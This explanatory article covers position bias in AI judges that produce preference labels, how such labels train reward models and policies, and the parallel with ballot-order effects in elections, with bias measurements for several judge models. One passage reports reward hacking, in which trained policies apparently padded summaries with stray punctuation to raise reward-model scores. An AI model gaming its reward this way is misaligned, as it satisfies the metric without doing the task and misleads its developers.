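# How small order effects in AI preference labels could compound through training

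## How AI comparison labels become a reward model and a policy

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a small piece of text) at a time, by assigning a probability to every token that could come next. Training on huge amounts of existing text makes its writing fluent but not necessarily useful, so developers add a later stage of training on comparisons. A person or another language model reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. After many thousands of these picks, the developers adjust the model to write more answers like the preferred ones. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when people do the picking, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when a language model does.

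A language model in that role is an AI judge, and each verdict recorded as training data is a preference label. The verdict should depend only on the two answers, but it can also depend on which came first. An order effect is any change in a choice caused by the order of the options, such as when a candidate's share of the vote depends on their place on the ballot. Position bias is a judge's systematic tendency to favour the option in a given place, first or second. How much this bias matters depends on how the labels are used. Developers combine many labels into a scoring system, then use the scores to change how a model behaves.

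### One comparison

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) had an AI judge compare summaries of Reddit posts. The author of one post had adopted kittens that turned out to have a parasite, and wanted the adoption fee back, although the agency had disclaimed liability for vet bills. One summary includes the disclaimer, the diagnosis (Giardia) and the question of how to get the fee back. The other is much shorter and includes only the parasite and the question of whether the owner can be reimbursed.

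The judge, a version of Google's PaLM 2 model, received all this in a single prompt, which began with instructions on what makes a summary good, followed by the post, "Summary 1" (the longer one), "Summary 2", and a request to explain which was better. The judge's explanation favoured Summary 1, mostly for its coherence and coverage. In their procedure, the researchers then add the explanation to the prompt, followed by "Preferred Summary=", and read off the probabilities that the model gives to "1" and "2" as the next token.

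Lee and colleagues keep both probabilities as the verdict, which makes a "soft" label. The label might be 0.6 for the longer kitten summary and 0.4 for the other. Many developers keep only the winner, and the stored record then has three parts, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists as the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response.

It makes sense to treat the verdict as a probability, even when the record holds only a winner, because the same judge can choose either summary from the same pair. When the researchers sampled the judge's explanation with more randomness, the judge chose the short summary and credited it with the Giardia diagnosis that only the longer one mentions.

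### From labels to scores

The next step needs a little arithmetic. If an event has probability p, its odds are p/(1 − p), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, a probability of 0.6 has log-odds of about 0.41, and a probability of 0.9 has log-odds of about 2.2. The logistic function goes the other way, from log-odds t back to a probability:

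σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

On the log-odds scale, separate influences on a choice add up, but the same addition can change the probability by different amounts. Adding 0.1 to the log-odds raises a 50% probability to about 52.5%, but raises a 95% probability by less than half a percentage point.

A reward model is a model that gives each answer a score, learned from preference labels. The usual way to connect scores with verdicts is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952 and long familiar from the ranking of sports teams. If two answers y1 and y2 have scores r1 and r2, then

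P(y1 beats y2) = σ(r1 − r2)

The difference between two scores is therefore the log-odds that the first answer beats the second. If the longer kitten summary scores 1.3 and the short one 0.5, the gap is 0.8 and the model predicts that the longer one wins 69% of the time. Equal scores mean an even chance. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change the predictions, because the gaps stay the same.

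To find the scores, developers minimise a loss, a number that measures how badly the model's predictions fit the labels. For preferred answers y⁺ and rejected answers y⁻ to prompts x, it is

L = −Σ log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

with the sum running over all the stored comparisons. If the reward model gave the winning kitten summary a 69% chance, this label adds 0.37 to the loss. Had the scores been the other way round, the label would have added 1.17. Each training step pushes the two scores apart in proportion to how surprising the label was, so a verdict that the model already predicts with confidence hardly moves it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), another textbook, describes the whole procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. With soft labels the loss has a second term for the losing answer, and it is smallest when the predicted probability equals the judge's probability.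 A verdict of 0.6 thus pulls the gap towards 0.41. A thousand winner-only labels on similar pairs, 600 of them going one way, pull it to the same place.

The "similar pairs" matter because an answer in a preference dataset typically takes part in only one comparison. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, contrast this with public leaderboards that use the same formula to rank chatbots. On one leaderboard, 130 chatbots took part in more than 26,000 comparisons each, on average. A single verdict is not enough to estimate a separate score for the kitten summary, so the reward model is a neural network that computes a score from the text itself, after learning which features of a text go with winning. One odd label does little harm, but the network learns whatever many labels have in common, including a mistake that the judge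 makes often enough.

### From scores to behaviour

The policy is the model that developers are training to write high-scoring answers. During training, it writes a summary of a post, the reward model scores the summary, and the training procedure makes summaries that score better than expected more likely and the rest less likely. If the longer kitten summary won because it kept the agency's disclaimer, and other labels followed the same pattern, the policy should become more likely to keep that sort of detail, including in summaries of posts on other subjects.

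Formally, policy training looks for the policy π that maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the expected reward of the answers that π generates. The second is a penalty for moving away from the starting model π₀. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) over the answers that π generates. It is zero if the two models behave identically. An answer that π generates four times as often as π₀ contributes log 4, or about 1.39, each time it is sampled.

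The penalty strength β sets how heavily the penalty counts relative to the reward, and a smaller β allows more change. Papers define β differently. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) uses β for the inverse, so a larger value means a weaker penalty. Lee and colleagues multiply the penalty by β and the reward by 1 − β, so their setting of 0.05 corresponds to about 0.053 in the formula above.

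The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates good judgement. Without it, the policy can learn to produce poor text that the reward model scores highly, which researchers call reward hacking. Even with the penalty, Lee and colleagues found that their trained policies often ended summaries with stray full stops and spaces, possibly because of reward hacking. They used a program to remove the extra symbols before showing the summaries to human raters.

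Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same target without a separate reward model. It fits the policy directly to the preference pairs, using what *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) describes as an implicit reward. DPO can use the judge's verdicts almost unchanged, so removing the reward model does not remove the judge's errors. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), for instance, the current policy writes two answers, an AI judge ranks them, and DPO trains the policy on that ranking.

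### Why laboratories use AI judges

The first reason to use AI labels is that they are cheaper. Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost about $0.06 and a human label about $0.67, at 2023 prices. The AI figure includes asking the judge twice, once with the answers in each order. The AI labels also worked about as well as human labels in training. Human raters preferred summaries from the policy trained on AI labels to those from the starting model 71% of the time, against 73% for a policy trained on human labels, and had no preference between the two trained policies.

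The other reason is scale. Olmo 3 is a family of models whose developers publish the training data along with the model, so the numbers can be checked. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a DPO dataset of about 260,000 prompts, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the judge for part of it. That part contains 125,000 pairs, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) assembled 40 million preference pairs and trained their reward models on 26 million of them, using a mixture of human checking, AI judges and automatic filters. The first, smaller stage of that project gathered about a million pairs. Closed laboratories publish less, but when Anthropic announced a new constitution for its model Claude in January 2026, it wrote that Claude produces rankings of possible responses, which can be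 used to train future versions of Claude.

Adding more preference pairs does not guarantee a better reward model. In a test on one round of their pipeline, Liu and colleagues found that filtering new pairs with AI judges alone raised the reward model's average score on standard tests by 0.1 points, which may be due to chance. Human curation raised it by 2.3 points. Their AI judges became more useful when the prompt included similar examples that people had already labelled.

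### Where order comes in

A prompt that contains two answers has to put one before the other. The judge prompt in *RM-OPD* (2026) gives the client's question, then Chatbot A's full response, then Chatbot B's, and the judge has to write a short critique and a verdict of A or B. Apart from the names, this prompt is close to the one Lee and colleagues used a few years earlier. In *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) name position bias as one of the drawbacks that come with the savings of AI feedback.

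Developers can avoid order effects by having the judge look at one answer at a time. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), which covers a Japanese model family, describes a judge that scores each of four answers separately, mostly on a scale from 1 to 10. The developers then pair up answers with very different scores. Each prompt contains only one answer, so there is no order between answers. But side-by-side comparison is still used at the largest scale. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes training one model by comparing each of the model's answers with a fixed answer from another company's model.

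Unlike a comparing judge, a standard reward model takes the prompt and one answer as input and outputs one number. The order in which the judge saw the two answers is not part of that input, and the three-part record described above doesn't include it. The formula couldn't use the order either, because swapping the answers only flips the prediction, as Sun and colleagues point out: σ(r2 − r1) = 1 − σ(r1 − r2). Suppose the longer kitten summary should have received a label of 0.55 but got 0.6 because it came first. The reward model then fits a gap of 0.41 between the two scores instead of 0.20, and the entire difference counts as a merit of the text.

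AI judges also tend to prefer longer answers, a better-known bias than order effects. In a fifth of the GPT-judged pairs for Olmo 3, the preferred answer was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one. Models trained on such pairs often learn to prefer length as well as quality, and their answers get noticeably longer. The Olmo 3 developers therefore limited the difference to 100 tokens in part of their data. However, a reward model can detect an answer's length but not the position in which the judge saw it. A bias towards the first answer can teach a specific false preference only if the answers shown first differ from the others in some way, for example because one model wrote most of them. If order is unrelated to the answers' content, the bias helps and hurts every kind of answer equally, and the more likely harm is a weaker training signal.

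Elections have a similar problem. The candidate listed first on a printed ballot tends to gain some extra votes, chiefly from people who know little about the contest, and the final count doesn't show why. The comparison is close because reward learning is itself a kind of vote count. Halpern and colleagues explain that, with unlimited comparisons and complete freedom in assigning scores, the Bradley–Terry model ranks the answers to a prompt exactly as the Borda count would. This eighteenth-century voting rule, applied here, orders answers by their chance of beating a randomly drawn rival. The AI case is more worrying in that a single judge may cast every vote in a dataset, while an electorate consists of many people with different habits. But there is also more hope of fixing it, because reordering two answers in a prompt is far easier than reprinting ballots.

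An order effect of two percentage points across a million labels amounts to 20,000 labels. At that sample size, chance alone would move the overall share by only about 0.05 points, so collecting more labels won't hide the effect or average it out. Whether it changes what a model learns depends on whether those 20,000 labels are spread across all kinds of answers or concentrated on one kind, and on what policy training does with the result.

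## How much ballot order shifts votes, and for which voters

Political scientists have studied ballot order since at least the 1920s. By the better estimates, being listed first adds roughly one to three percentage points to a candidate's vote share in most contests where voters know little about the candidates, and close to zero in the most prominent contests. Effects this small are easy to confuse with other advantages, because many election rules list stronger candidates first.

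### Why researchers look for random order

Until 1975, California listed incumbents first in most statewide elections. Incumbents tend to win anyway, so the success of first-listed candidates there did not show that order affected votes. Alphabetical ballots are also hard to interpret, because candidates listed first may gain votes from their names rather than their position. *The Impact of Candidate Name Order on Election Outcomes* (Miller and Krosnick, 1998) points out that people tend to like their own initials and names they meet often, and both tendencies favour surnames from early in the alphabet. In the telephone book for Columbus, Ohio, surnames from the first half of the alphabet filled 655 pages and the rest filled 374.

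When a lottery decides who is listed first, the first-listed candidates are on average as experienced, well funded and popular as the others, so a consistent difference in their results must come from order. Some chance differences between the groups will remain, but they shrink as the number of separate draws grows.

California adopted a lottery for ballot order after its Supreme Court ruled against both older systems. Officials put the 26 letters into identical capsules, shake the container and draw them one by one, and the drawn order replaces the usual alphabet for that election. Firoozi and Carney (2025) explain in *Rational Inattention and the Size of Government* that the draw takes place after the deadline for entering the race, so nobody can decide to run because of a favorable letter. The lottery seems to work as intended. In the local races that Meredith and Salant (2012) examined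 in *On the Causes and Consequences of Ballot Order Effects*, incumbents made up 35.0% of first-listed candidates, against 34.2% expected by chance.

In a local race, all voters see the same order, so researchers have to compare many races. For statewide offices, California also rotates the names. The lottery sets the order in the first of 80 districts, and in each following district the top name moves to the bottom. Researchers can then compare the same candidate's results in different positions, but each election has only one random draw.

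Comparing districts where a candidate is listed first with districts where he is listed last can give a badly wrong estimate of the effect of ballot order, as it did for George W. Bush in the 2000 presidential election. Krosnick, Miller and Michael Tichy reported that Bush did about 9.5 points better in California districts where he was listed first than where he was last. But Ho and Imai (2008), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment*, found almost the same pattern in the share of registered Republicans, which ballot order could not have affected because officials recorded it before the election. With seven candidates, Bush was first in only 11 or 12 districts, and these happened to be more Republican than the ones where he was last. When Ho and Imai compared first place with all the other places together, the gap fell to about one point, which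 was statistically indistinguishable from zero. An explainer by the MIT Election Lab, updated in October 2026, still includes the original figure without the objection.

### How many votes first place is worth

Some researchers report the gain in vote share from being listed first rather than last, while others compare being listed first with the average of all other positions. In a two-candidate race, these are the same number. If a candidate gets 51% of the vote when listed first and 49% when listed second, being listed first adds two points to the candidate's share. The candidate's margin moves by four points, from trailing by two to leading by two, because every vote one candidate gains is a vote the other loses.

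Miller and Krosnick compared the effects of being listed first and last on the ballot in 118 races held in 1992 in Ohio's three largest counties. Ohio rotates names from precinct to precinct, which isn't truly random, but precincts with different name orders appeared similar. In the county that includes Cleveland, the researchers ran 696 tests for differences in income, education, race and similar traits. Only five were statistically significant, while chance alone could have produced about 35.

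Order effects were significant in 57 of the 118 races (48%), and about nine in ten of these effects favoured candidates near the top. In these races, candidates received an average of 2.3 percentage points more of the vote when listed first than when listed last. This average overstates the effect in a typical race because it leaves out the races with smaller effects. In two-candidate races without a significant effect, three-quarters of the differences still favoured the first name, but by only 1.1 points on average.

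Ho and Imai used California's ballot-order lottery to compare being listed first with being listed anywhere else, for 473 candidates in 80 statewide races between 1978 and 2002. In general elections, Democrats gained 0.05 percentage points from being first and Republicans lost 0.06, both well within the margin of error. Minor-party candidates gained between 0.2 and 0.6 points, which is a lot for a candidate with 1% of the vote. In primaries, where candidates compete for their own party's nomination, Democrats gained 1.9 points and Republicans 2.2. Some minor-party candidates gained more than six points of their party's much smaller primary vote.

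The finding for major parties helps explain the results of a more sceptical study. R. Michael Alvarez, Betsy Sinclair and Richard Hasen studied California's 1998 general election and, according to the MIT Election Lab, found that some candidates lost votes by being listed first, and that being listed last helped as often as being listed first. If the true effect on most of these candidates is near zero, about half the estimates should be positive and half negative. The study is therefore evidence against a universal advantage for the first name, but not against an advantage in primaries or obscure local races.

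The largest samples come from local elections. *Alphabet Soup* (Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard, 2025) analysed 29,076 California local elections from 1995 to 2021. Among races with the same number of candidates, being listed first raised a candidate's vote share by 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points. The raw gap is much larger, with first-listed candidates averaging 33% of the vote and the others 22.9%. Most of that gap arises because first-listed candidates come disproportionately from small races, where the average share is larger. Half the candidates in a two-candidate race are listed first, compared with a tenth of those in a ten-candidate race.

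Firoozi and Carney estimated an effect of 1.5 points for about 23,000 local elections from 1996 to 2023. They used the same archive of results, so the agreement mainly shows that the estimate does not depend on one team's choice of methods.

The largest recent estimates come from Texas, where each county draws its own ballot order. In *The Ballot Order Effect Is Huge* (2017), Darren Grant analysed 24 statewide contests in the 2014 primaries and runoffs. In judicial races and others far down the ballot, moving from last place to first raised a candidate's share by nearly ten points. The effect was small only in a few high-profile races. Grant's later work estimated that order influences only 2% of voters, according to Ballot Access News. The Texas figure compares first place with last in little-known primary contests, so it shouldn't be used as an estimate of ballot order effects in general.

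### From vote share to winning

A gain in vote share changes who wins only if the race is close enough. The change in a candidate's chance of winning is therefore different from the change in vote share, and is often larger.

Meredith and Salant measured how being listed first affected a candidate's chance of winning in 7,846 California city council, school board and community college races. Many of these races fill two or three seats at once, so without order effects the first-listed candidate would have won 50.3% of the time. First-listed candidates won 55.1% of the time. The 4.8-point difference means they won about one in ten of the races they would otherwise have lost, or about one in twenty of all races.

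In the two-candidate races, being listed first added about 1.3 points to a candidate's share of the vote, compared with an order that favoured nobody. This moved the gap between the candidates by about 2.5 points, enough to change the result if the first-listed candidate would otherwise have lost by less than that. First-listed candidates won 53.1% of these races instead of 50%, so if the effect was the same in every race, being listed first turned a narrow loss into a win in about three of every hundred races.

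The effect is bigger in crowded races. In 523 contests with five candidates and two seats, each ballot position would have had about 209 winners if order didn't matter. The first position had 247 and the fourth had 174. The gain in vote share is larger in these contests, at about three points, and candidates for the last seat may also be closer in votes.

Freeder and colleagues found that being listed first raised the chance of winning by 4.7 to 5.8 percentage points in their larger sample, more than three times the gain in vote share of about 1.5 points. The ratio between the two depends on how close the races are. If every race were a landslide, a 1.5-point gain would change no results.

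Other researchers have counted the races in which the order effect exceeds the winner's margin. Ho and Imai estimated that it may have done so in 7 of 59 primaries. Miller and Krosnick found that if the county had used only one name order, the choice of order would have determined the winner in four Ohio races, or 3%. Such counts are easy to misread because the winner may not have been the candidate whom order helped. In Meredith and Salant's Australian example, the estimated advantage was larger than the margin in 40 of 595 races, but the winner was listed first in only five of those 40.

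The consequences can last beyond election day. Meredith and Salant found that candidates elected from first place were more likely to lose the next time, as one would expect if some of them had won by luck. Firoozi and Carney also found that local governments put fewer tax and borrowing measures to a vote in the four years after an election in which an incumbent was listed first.

### Which voters follow the order

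The usual explanation is that order affects voters who know little about the candidates. A voter who strongly prefers one candidate will look for that name anywhere on the ballot, but a voter with no real preference needs some other way to choose.

The contrast between primaries and general elections is good evidence that ballot order matters more when voters lack other cues, such as party labels. Voters who know nothing about the candidates can still choose by party in a general election, but not in a primary, where all the candidates belong to the same party. Democrats and Republicans gained nothing measurable from being listed first in general elections, but gained about two percentage points in primaries. Primaries also tend to have more candidates and draw different voters, though, so the missing party cue may not explain the whole difference.

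Miller and Krosnick reached a similar conclusion by comparing races on the same ballots in Ohio. Order effects were about 1.3 points larger in races without party labels. They were about 1.6 points smaller in the races with the most newspaper coverage than in those with the least, and larger in races that many voters left blank. The county with the largest effects had the least educated voters. But the study compared only three counties, and that county also used different voting machines, so education is only one possible explanation.

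In the Ohio data, order effects were smaller in later races, after allowing for party labels, coverage and incumbents. This does not fit well with the idea that voters rely more on order as they tire towards the end of a long ballot. Miller and Krosnick suggest that tired voters may have started to choose at random, but they call the matter a mystery.

Firoozi and Carney treat voters' ignorance as what economists call rational inattention. Learning about candidates takes effort, and voters should put in more when the office matters more to them. Consistent with this, being listed first gained candidates 0.9 points in races for county offices, 1.2 in city races, and 2.0 in races for school boards and other special districts. The gain was about four points for public finance officers and school superintendents, and roughly zero for mayors. The researchers also used Google searches to measure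 public interest, and their model predicts a gain of 2.3 points for the least-searched offices and a slight loss for the most-searched.

Grant's Texas results, which differ between famous and obscure contests, also support this, but Ho and Imai found no clear relation between the prominence of a statewide office and the size of the order effect. The exception was the race for California's superintendent of education, where candidates gained several points from being listed first. That was also the only nonpartisan office in their data, so they could not tell whether the missing party labels or the office's low profile caused the gain.

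Meredith and Salant conclude that the first-place advantage is similar across contexts. It was only 0.8 points larger in statewide general elections, with a standard error of 1.0, although they had expected these elections to enlarge it by bringing in many voters who know nothing about the local candidates. It also hardly differed between school board and city council races. In earlier work on Ohio city councils, they found similar advantages in partisan and nonpartisan races.

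This challenges the simplest version of the low-information account, but the comparison is fairly weak. All the California races were local and nonpartisan, so voters in every group probably knew little. The estimate is also imprecise, with a standard error of 1.0, so the advantage could be nearly three points larger in statewide general elections, on top of an average of 4.4. With more data, Freeder and colleagues found a gain in vote share of 1.1 points when local elections stood alone and 1.5 points when they coincided with presidential elections. The difference is in the expected direction but could be due to chance (p = 0.12).

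On balance, the evidence supports the view that low information explains the big differences, such as between a governor's race and a primary for a minor office. This account is much less reliable for predicting differences among obscure races. None of the main studies observed what individual voters knew. The same 1.5-point gain in the vote totals could come from a few people who always pick the first name or from many who lean slightly towards it.

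### Why the first name gains

Voters' lack of information may explain when ballot order matters, but it doesn't explain why the first name would benefit. Voters who know nothing about the candidates could just as well pick the last name.

A common explanation is satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for taking the first acceptable option instead of looking for the best. Ho and Imai use a version in which considering each further name takes some effort, and the voter stops reading once the likely benefit of another name is smaller than that effort. The model predicts larger effects in longer lists, which they found, and no advantage for the last name.

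Meredith and Salant tested whether satisficing explains the order effect, using races in which each voter has two or three votes. A satisficing voter reads down the list and supports every acceptable candidate until the votes run out. A voter with two votes always has one left on reaching the second name, so the first and second candidates should do equally well. But in races with several seats, first-listed candidates won 6.9 percentage points more often than second-listed ones. Some voters may not have known that they could cast more than one vote, but modelling that case did not reproduce the sharp drop after the first name. Satisficing may still contribute to the effect, but this simple version can't explain the results on its own.

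Miller and Krosnick favour a different explanation. People who consider a candidate tend to search their memory for reasons to vote for that person, and they search less thoroughly as they tire, so they think of more reasons to support candidates listed early. If voters can think only of reasons against the candidates, the same process should help the candidate listed last. This explanation requires voters to have some information, because otherwise they have no reasons to recall.

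In *Order Effects of Ballot Position without Information-Induced Confirmatory Bias* (2011), Johnson and Miles held a mock election in which 720 people chose among six invented, meaningless parties, with each party's position balanced across voters. The first and last parties on the list both received fewer votes than the rest. When the researchers repeated the exercise with six real British parties, the position effect disappeared. Pure guessing therefore doesn't always favour the first option. However, an older experiment that Miller and Krosnick describe found a strong lean towards the first of two unknown candidates. The results may differ because guessers avoid the ends of a list of six, which they can't do with only two options.

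Voters may also treat the top spot as a sign of approval, which PoliSciData's *Unpacking Ballot Order Effects* calls implied endorsement. This would be sensible in the several states that list parties by their past success, since first place there carries some information. California sets the order by lottery, so first place means nothing, but the effect still exists. That does not rule out implied endorsement, because voters may not know about the lottery.

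Firoozi and Carney's results suggest that voters combine order with other clues. In school races, being listed first gained candidates about 3.0 points if their job title on the ballot showed experience in education, and 1.7 if it didn't. In city council races, it gained candidates with experience in city government 2.8 points and others 1.0. Perhaps some voters read down the list until they find someone who looks qualified, which is satisficing with a higher standard than mere acceptability. In races with at least five candidates, the last candidate listed also gained about 0.6 points, contrary to Ho and Imai's model.

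These mechanisms could each affect different voters. They apply to choosing one or a few names from a list. *Analyzing Ballot Order Effects When Voters Rank Candidates* (Atsusaka, 2024) extends the analysis to elections in which voters rank the candidates. In those elections, order can also influence second and third choices, so the gain from being listed first doesn't capture the whole effect.

### Which candidates gain most

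An average gain of 1.5 points can hide large differences among candidates. Freeder and colleagues estimated the gain separately by gender and ethnicity, which they inferred from names. They left incumbents out of these estimates:

| First-listed candidates | Gain in vote share (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| White | 1.2 |
| Non-white | 1.9 |
| Men | 1.3 |
| Women | 1.5 |
| Non-white men | 1.8 |
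| Non-white women | 2.2 |

The difference between white and non-white candidates is statistically significant, but the differences between men and women are not. The gap is larger for the chance of winning, which first place raised by almost nine percentage points for non-white women and just under 2.5 for white men. Some candidates therefore benefit more than others from being listed first, even when a lottery gives them all the same chance of it.

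The researchers explain the ethnic gap by the attention that first place brings, which helps candidates most when voters would otherwise overlook them. The gap was widest in the least Democratic counties, where non-white candidates gained about three points and white candidates about one. There was almost no gap in the most Democratic counties. The ethnic gap also appeared mainly among women in presidential years and mainly among men in midterm years. Results from such fine divisions of the data deserve less trust, because the theory doesn't predict this switch and small groups often produce patterns by chance.

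Firoozi and Carney found that women gained about 0.5 points more than men from being listed first, a statistically significant difference. Freeder and colleagues estimated a difference of 0.2 points, which was not significant. These two large California studies may conflict less than they seem to, since both estimates slightly favour women and the samples differ. Firoozi and Carney also found an extra gain of about 0.5 points for Hispanic candidates, which agrees with Freeder and colleagues' result on ethnicity.

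Strong candidates also benefit more. In Firoozi and Carney's data, incumbents gained about 2.9 points from being listed first, while other candidates gained 0.9. This is some evidence against the idea that first place mainly helps overlooked candidates. In Meredith and Salant's races with five candidates and two seats, candidates near the bottom of the range of vote shares gained 2.3 points and those near the top gained 4.4.

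Part of this may be arithmetic. The weaker candidates in those races had a share of about 19% and the stronger ones about 60%, on a scale that allows for voters having two votes each. Adding 0.15 to the log-odds raises the lower share by 2.4 points and the higher one by 3.5 points. The remaining difference is within the margin of error. The ethnic gap is harder to explain this way. White and non-white candidates received almost the same share of the vote when they were not listed first, so an equal increase in log-odds should have given them equal gains.

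## How strongly AI judges favour a position

Position bias in AI judges is easier to measure than ballot order effects, because a judge can compare the same two answers in both orders. Any difference between the two verdicts comes from order or from chance. Nobody can rerun an election with the names in a different order, so researchers have to estimate the effect from ballots where the order was set by lottery or rotated. The published figures for AI judges are still hard to compare, because researchers count different things and sometimes give them the same name.

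### Picks, flips and repeats

The first-shown pick rate is the share of verdicts that favour the answer shown first. When the judge compares every pair in both orders, each answer comes first equally often, so a rate of 50% means no net lean towards either position. If the rate is s, the net lean towards the first answer is 2s − 1. A judge that picks the first answer 60% of the time has a net lean of 20 percentage points.

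Many papers instead report the flip rate, the share of pairs where the judge picks a different answer after the order changes. A judge can have a high flip rate without favouring either position. For example, a judge that decides every verdict by a fair coin toss would flip on about half of all pairs, while still picking the first-shown answer about half the time.

A weighted coin shows how loosely the flip rate follows the lean. Take evenly matched answers, and suppose that the judge picks the first one with probability s, independently each time. A flip occurs if the judge picks the first position twice, with probability s², or the second position twice, with probability (1 − s)²:

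flip rate = s² + (1 − s)² = ½ + ½(2s − 1)²

When s is 60%, the lean is 20 points but the flip rate is only 52%, barely above the fair coin's 50%. When s is 75%, the lean is 50 points and the flip rate is 62.5%. The flip rate is also 62.5% when s is 25%, so it doesn't show the direction of the bias either.

If a paper gives the direction of the flips, the net lean follows by counting, with no assumption about independence. A judge that sticks with the same answer after a swap has picked each position once. A judge that flips has picked one position twice. The net lean is therefore the share of pairs on which the judge picked the first position twice, minus the share on which it picked the second position twice. (Ties complicate this slightly.)

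Neither number separates the effect of order from chance within a single pair. To do that, researchers measure repetition stability by sending the judge an identical prompt several times and recording how often it returns its most common verdict. A judge that chooses by flipping a fair coin changes its verdict just as often when the order stays the same as when it is swapped, so order can't be the cause of those changes.

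### Measurements on ordinary and near-identical pairs

*Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) collected more than 150,000 verdicts from 15 judges on MT-Bench, which covers general tasks such as writing and maths, and DevBench, which covers software design. Each comparison paired an answer from one of about 40 models with an answer from a fixed reference model, and the judge saw the pair in both orders.

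The researchers also repeated a sample of the prompts three times. Most judges scored above 0.85 for repetition stability, but a fair coin with two options would average 0.75 over three tosses. The best judges did much better. GPT-4's score of 0.97 on MT-Bench implies that two repeats of the same prompt disagreed about 6% of the time, while its verdicts flipped on 18% of pairs when the answers were swapped. GPT-4o almost never changed its verdict on a repeat but still flipped on 24% of pairs, so chance explains only a small part of either judge's flips.

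Shi and colleagues score the direction of position bias from −1 (always the first position) to 1 (always the second). This score is the net lean with its sign reversed, so it can be used to calculate how often their judges picked the option shown first. The resulting rates are approximate where judges could declare a tie.

| Judge | MT-Bench: flip rate | MT-Bench: first-shown pick rate | DevBench: flip rate | DevBench: first-shown pick rate |
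|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 18% | 49% | 17% | 56.5% |
| GPT-4o | 24% | 56% | 20% | 56% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18% | 49.5% | 24% | 39% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 30% | 39% | 31% | 35.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 43% | 41% | 77% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 23% | 45% | 21% | 49.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20% | 52.5% | 11% | 51.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 45% | 60.5% | 46% | 72.5% |

On MT-Bench, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the same flip rate and almost no preference for either position. On DevBench, one favours the first answer and the other favours the second. A judge that passes a test for position bias on one kind of task may therefore fail it on another.

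These answers came from models of very different ability, so many of the comparisons were easy. Lech Mazur (@LechMazur, 2026), who publishes AI benchmarks, built a much harder test in which judges compare two lightly edited versions of the same story. When he announced it in April 2026, the median judge flipped on 45% of the pairs where it reached a decision, and judges picked the version shown first 63% of the time on average. In a later version, with 193 story pairs and 36 models, those figures are 41.3% and 64.3%.

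Under the formula for even pairs, a judge that picks the first-shown story 64.3% of the time should flip on 54.1% of pairs, and no judge should flip on fewer than half. The typical judge flipped on fewer than half, so it must have had some repeatable preference between the stories, however similar they were. A judge with exactly this pick rate and the typical judge's flip rate would pick the first position twice on about 35% of pairs, the second position twice on 6%, and the same story both times on 59%.

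Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, show that a judge can have an extreme lean on less contrived material. Their pairs are summaries of news articles, written by 16 different systems. Three judges saw 1,000 pairs in both orders and could declare a tie:

| Judge | Picked first position twice | Picked second position twice | Estimated order term (b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38 pairs | 68 pairs | −0.2 |
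| GPT-4o-mini | 27 pairs | 273 pairs | −1.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 pair | 794 pairs | −4.7 |

The order term b is the amount that coming first adds to an answer's log-odds of winning, so a negative value favours the second answer. (The table's values of b are double the parameter that Zhang and colleagues use.) Leaving ties aside, a b of −4.7 means that the first of two equally good summaries wins about 1% of the time. It wins 24% of the time with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and 45% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a rate the researchers could not distinguish from an even chance.

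One possible reason for Claude Haiku 4.5's result is that the prompt required a single-letter answer without reasoning. But reasoning does not reliably prevent the problem. The worst judge in the first run of Mazur's benchmark was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at a high reasoning setting, which flipped on 66% of pairs, while the expected rate from chance alone is at most 50%.

"Flip rate" can also mean how often a judge's verdicts on the same pair disagree across repeats, with no deliberate swap. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two OpenAI models to judge 29 pairs of answers 50 times each, and counted the share of verdicts that disagreed with the majority for that pair. The average was 13.6%. This is an imperfect measure of repeatability because the procedure shuffled the order of the answers between repeats. It is not directly comparable with Mazur's 41.3%.

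Yagubyan also reports a first-position bias, because GPT-4o-mini favoured answer A on 21 of the 29 questions. But GPT-4o-mini also wrote every answer A, so, as the paper acknowledges, it may have favoured its own writing. The other judge, GPT-4.1-mini, favoured answer A on 17 questions, which is well within the range expected by chance. These results are weak evidence of a position bias, though they are good evidence that single verdicts can be unstable.

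### Whether larger models are less biased

The belief that larger judges have less position bias goes back at least to 2023, when Lee and colleagues reached that conclusion after testing three sizes of PaLM 2 on pairs of Reddit summaries. The largest model changed its choice on 18% of pairs when the summaries were swapped, the middle one on 21% and the smallest on 56%.

Their figures on direction complicate the pattern. When the largest model flipped, it chose the first position 94% of the time, while the two smaller models chose the second position 91% and 99% of the time. This means the three models picked the first-shown option about 58%, 41% and 23% of the time overall. The largest and middle models had leans of nearly the same size, about 16 and 17 points, in opposite directions.

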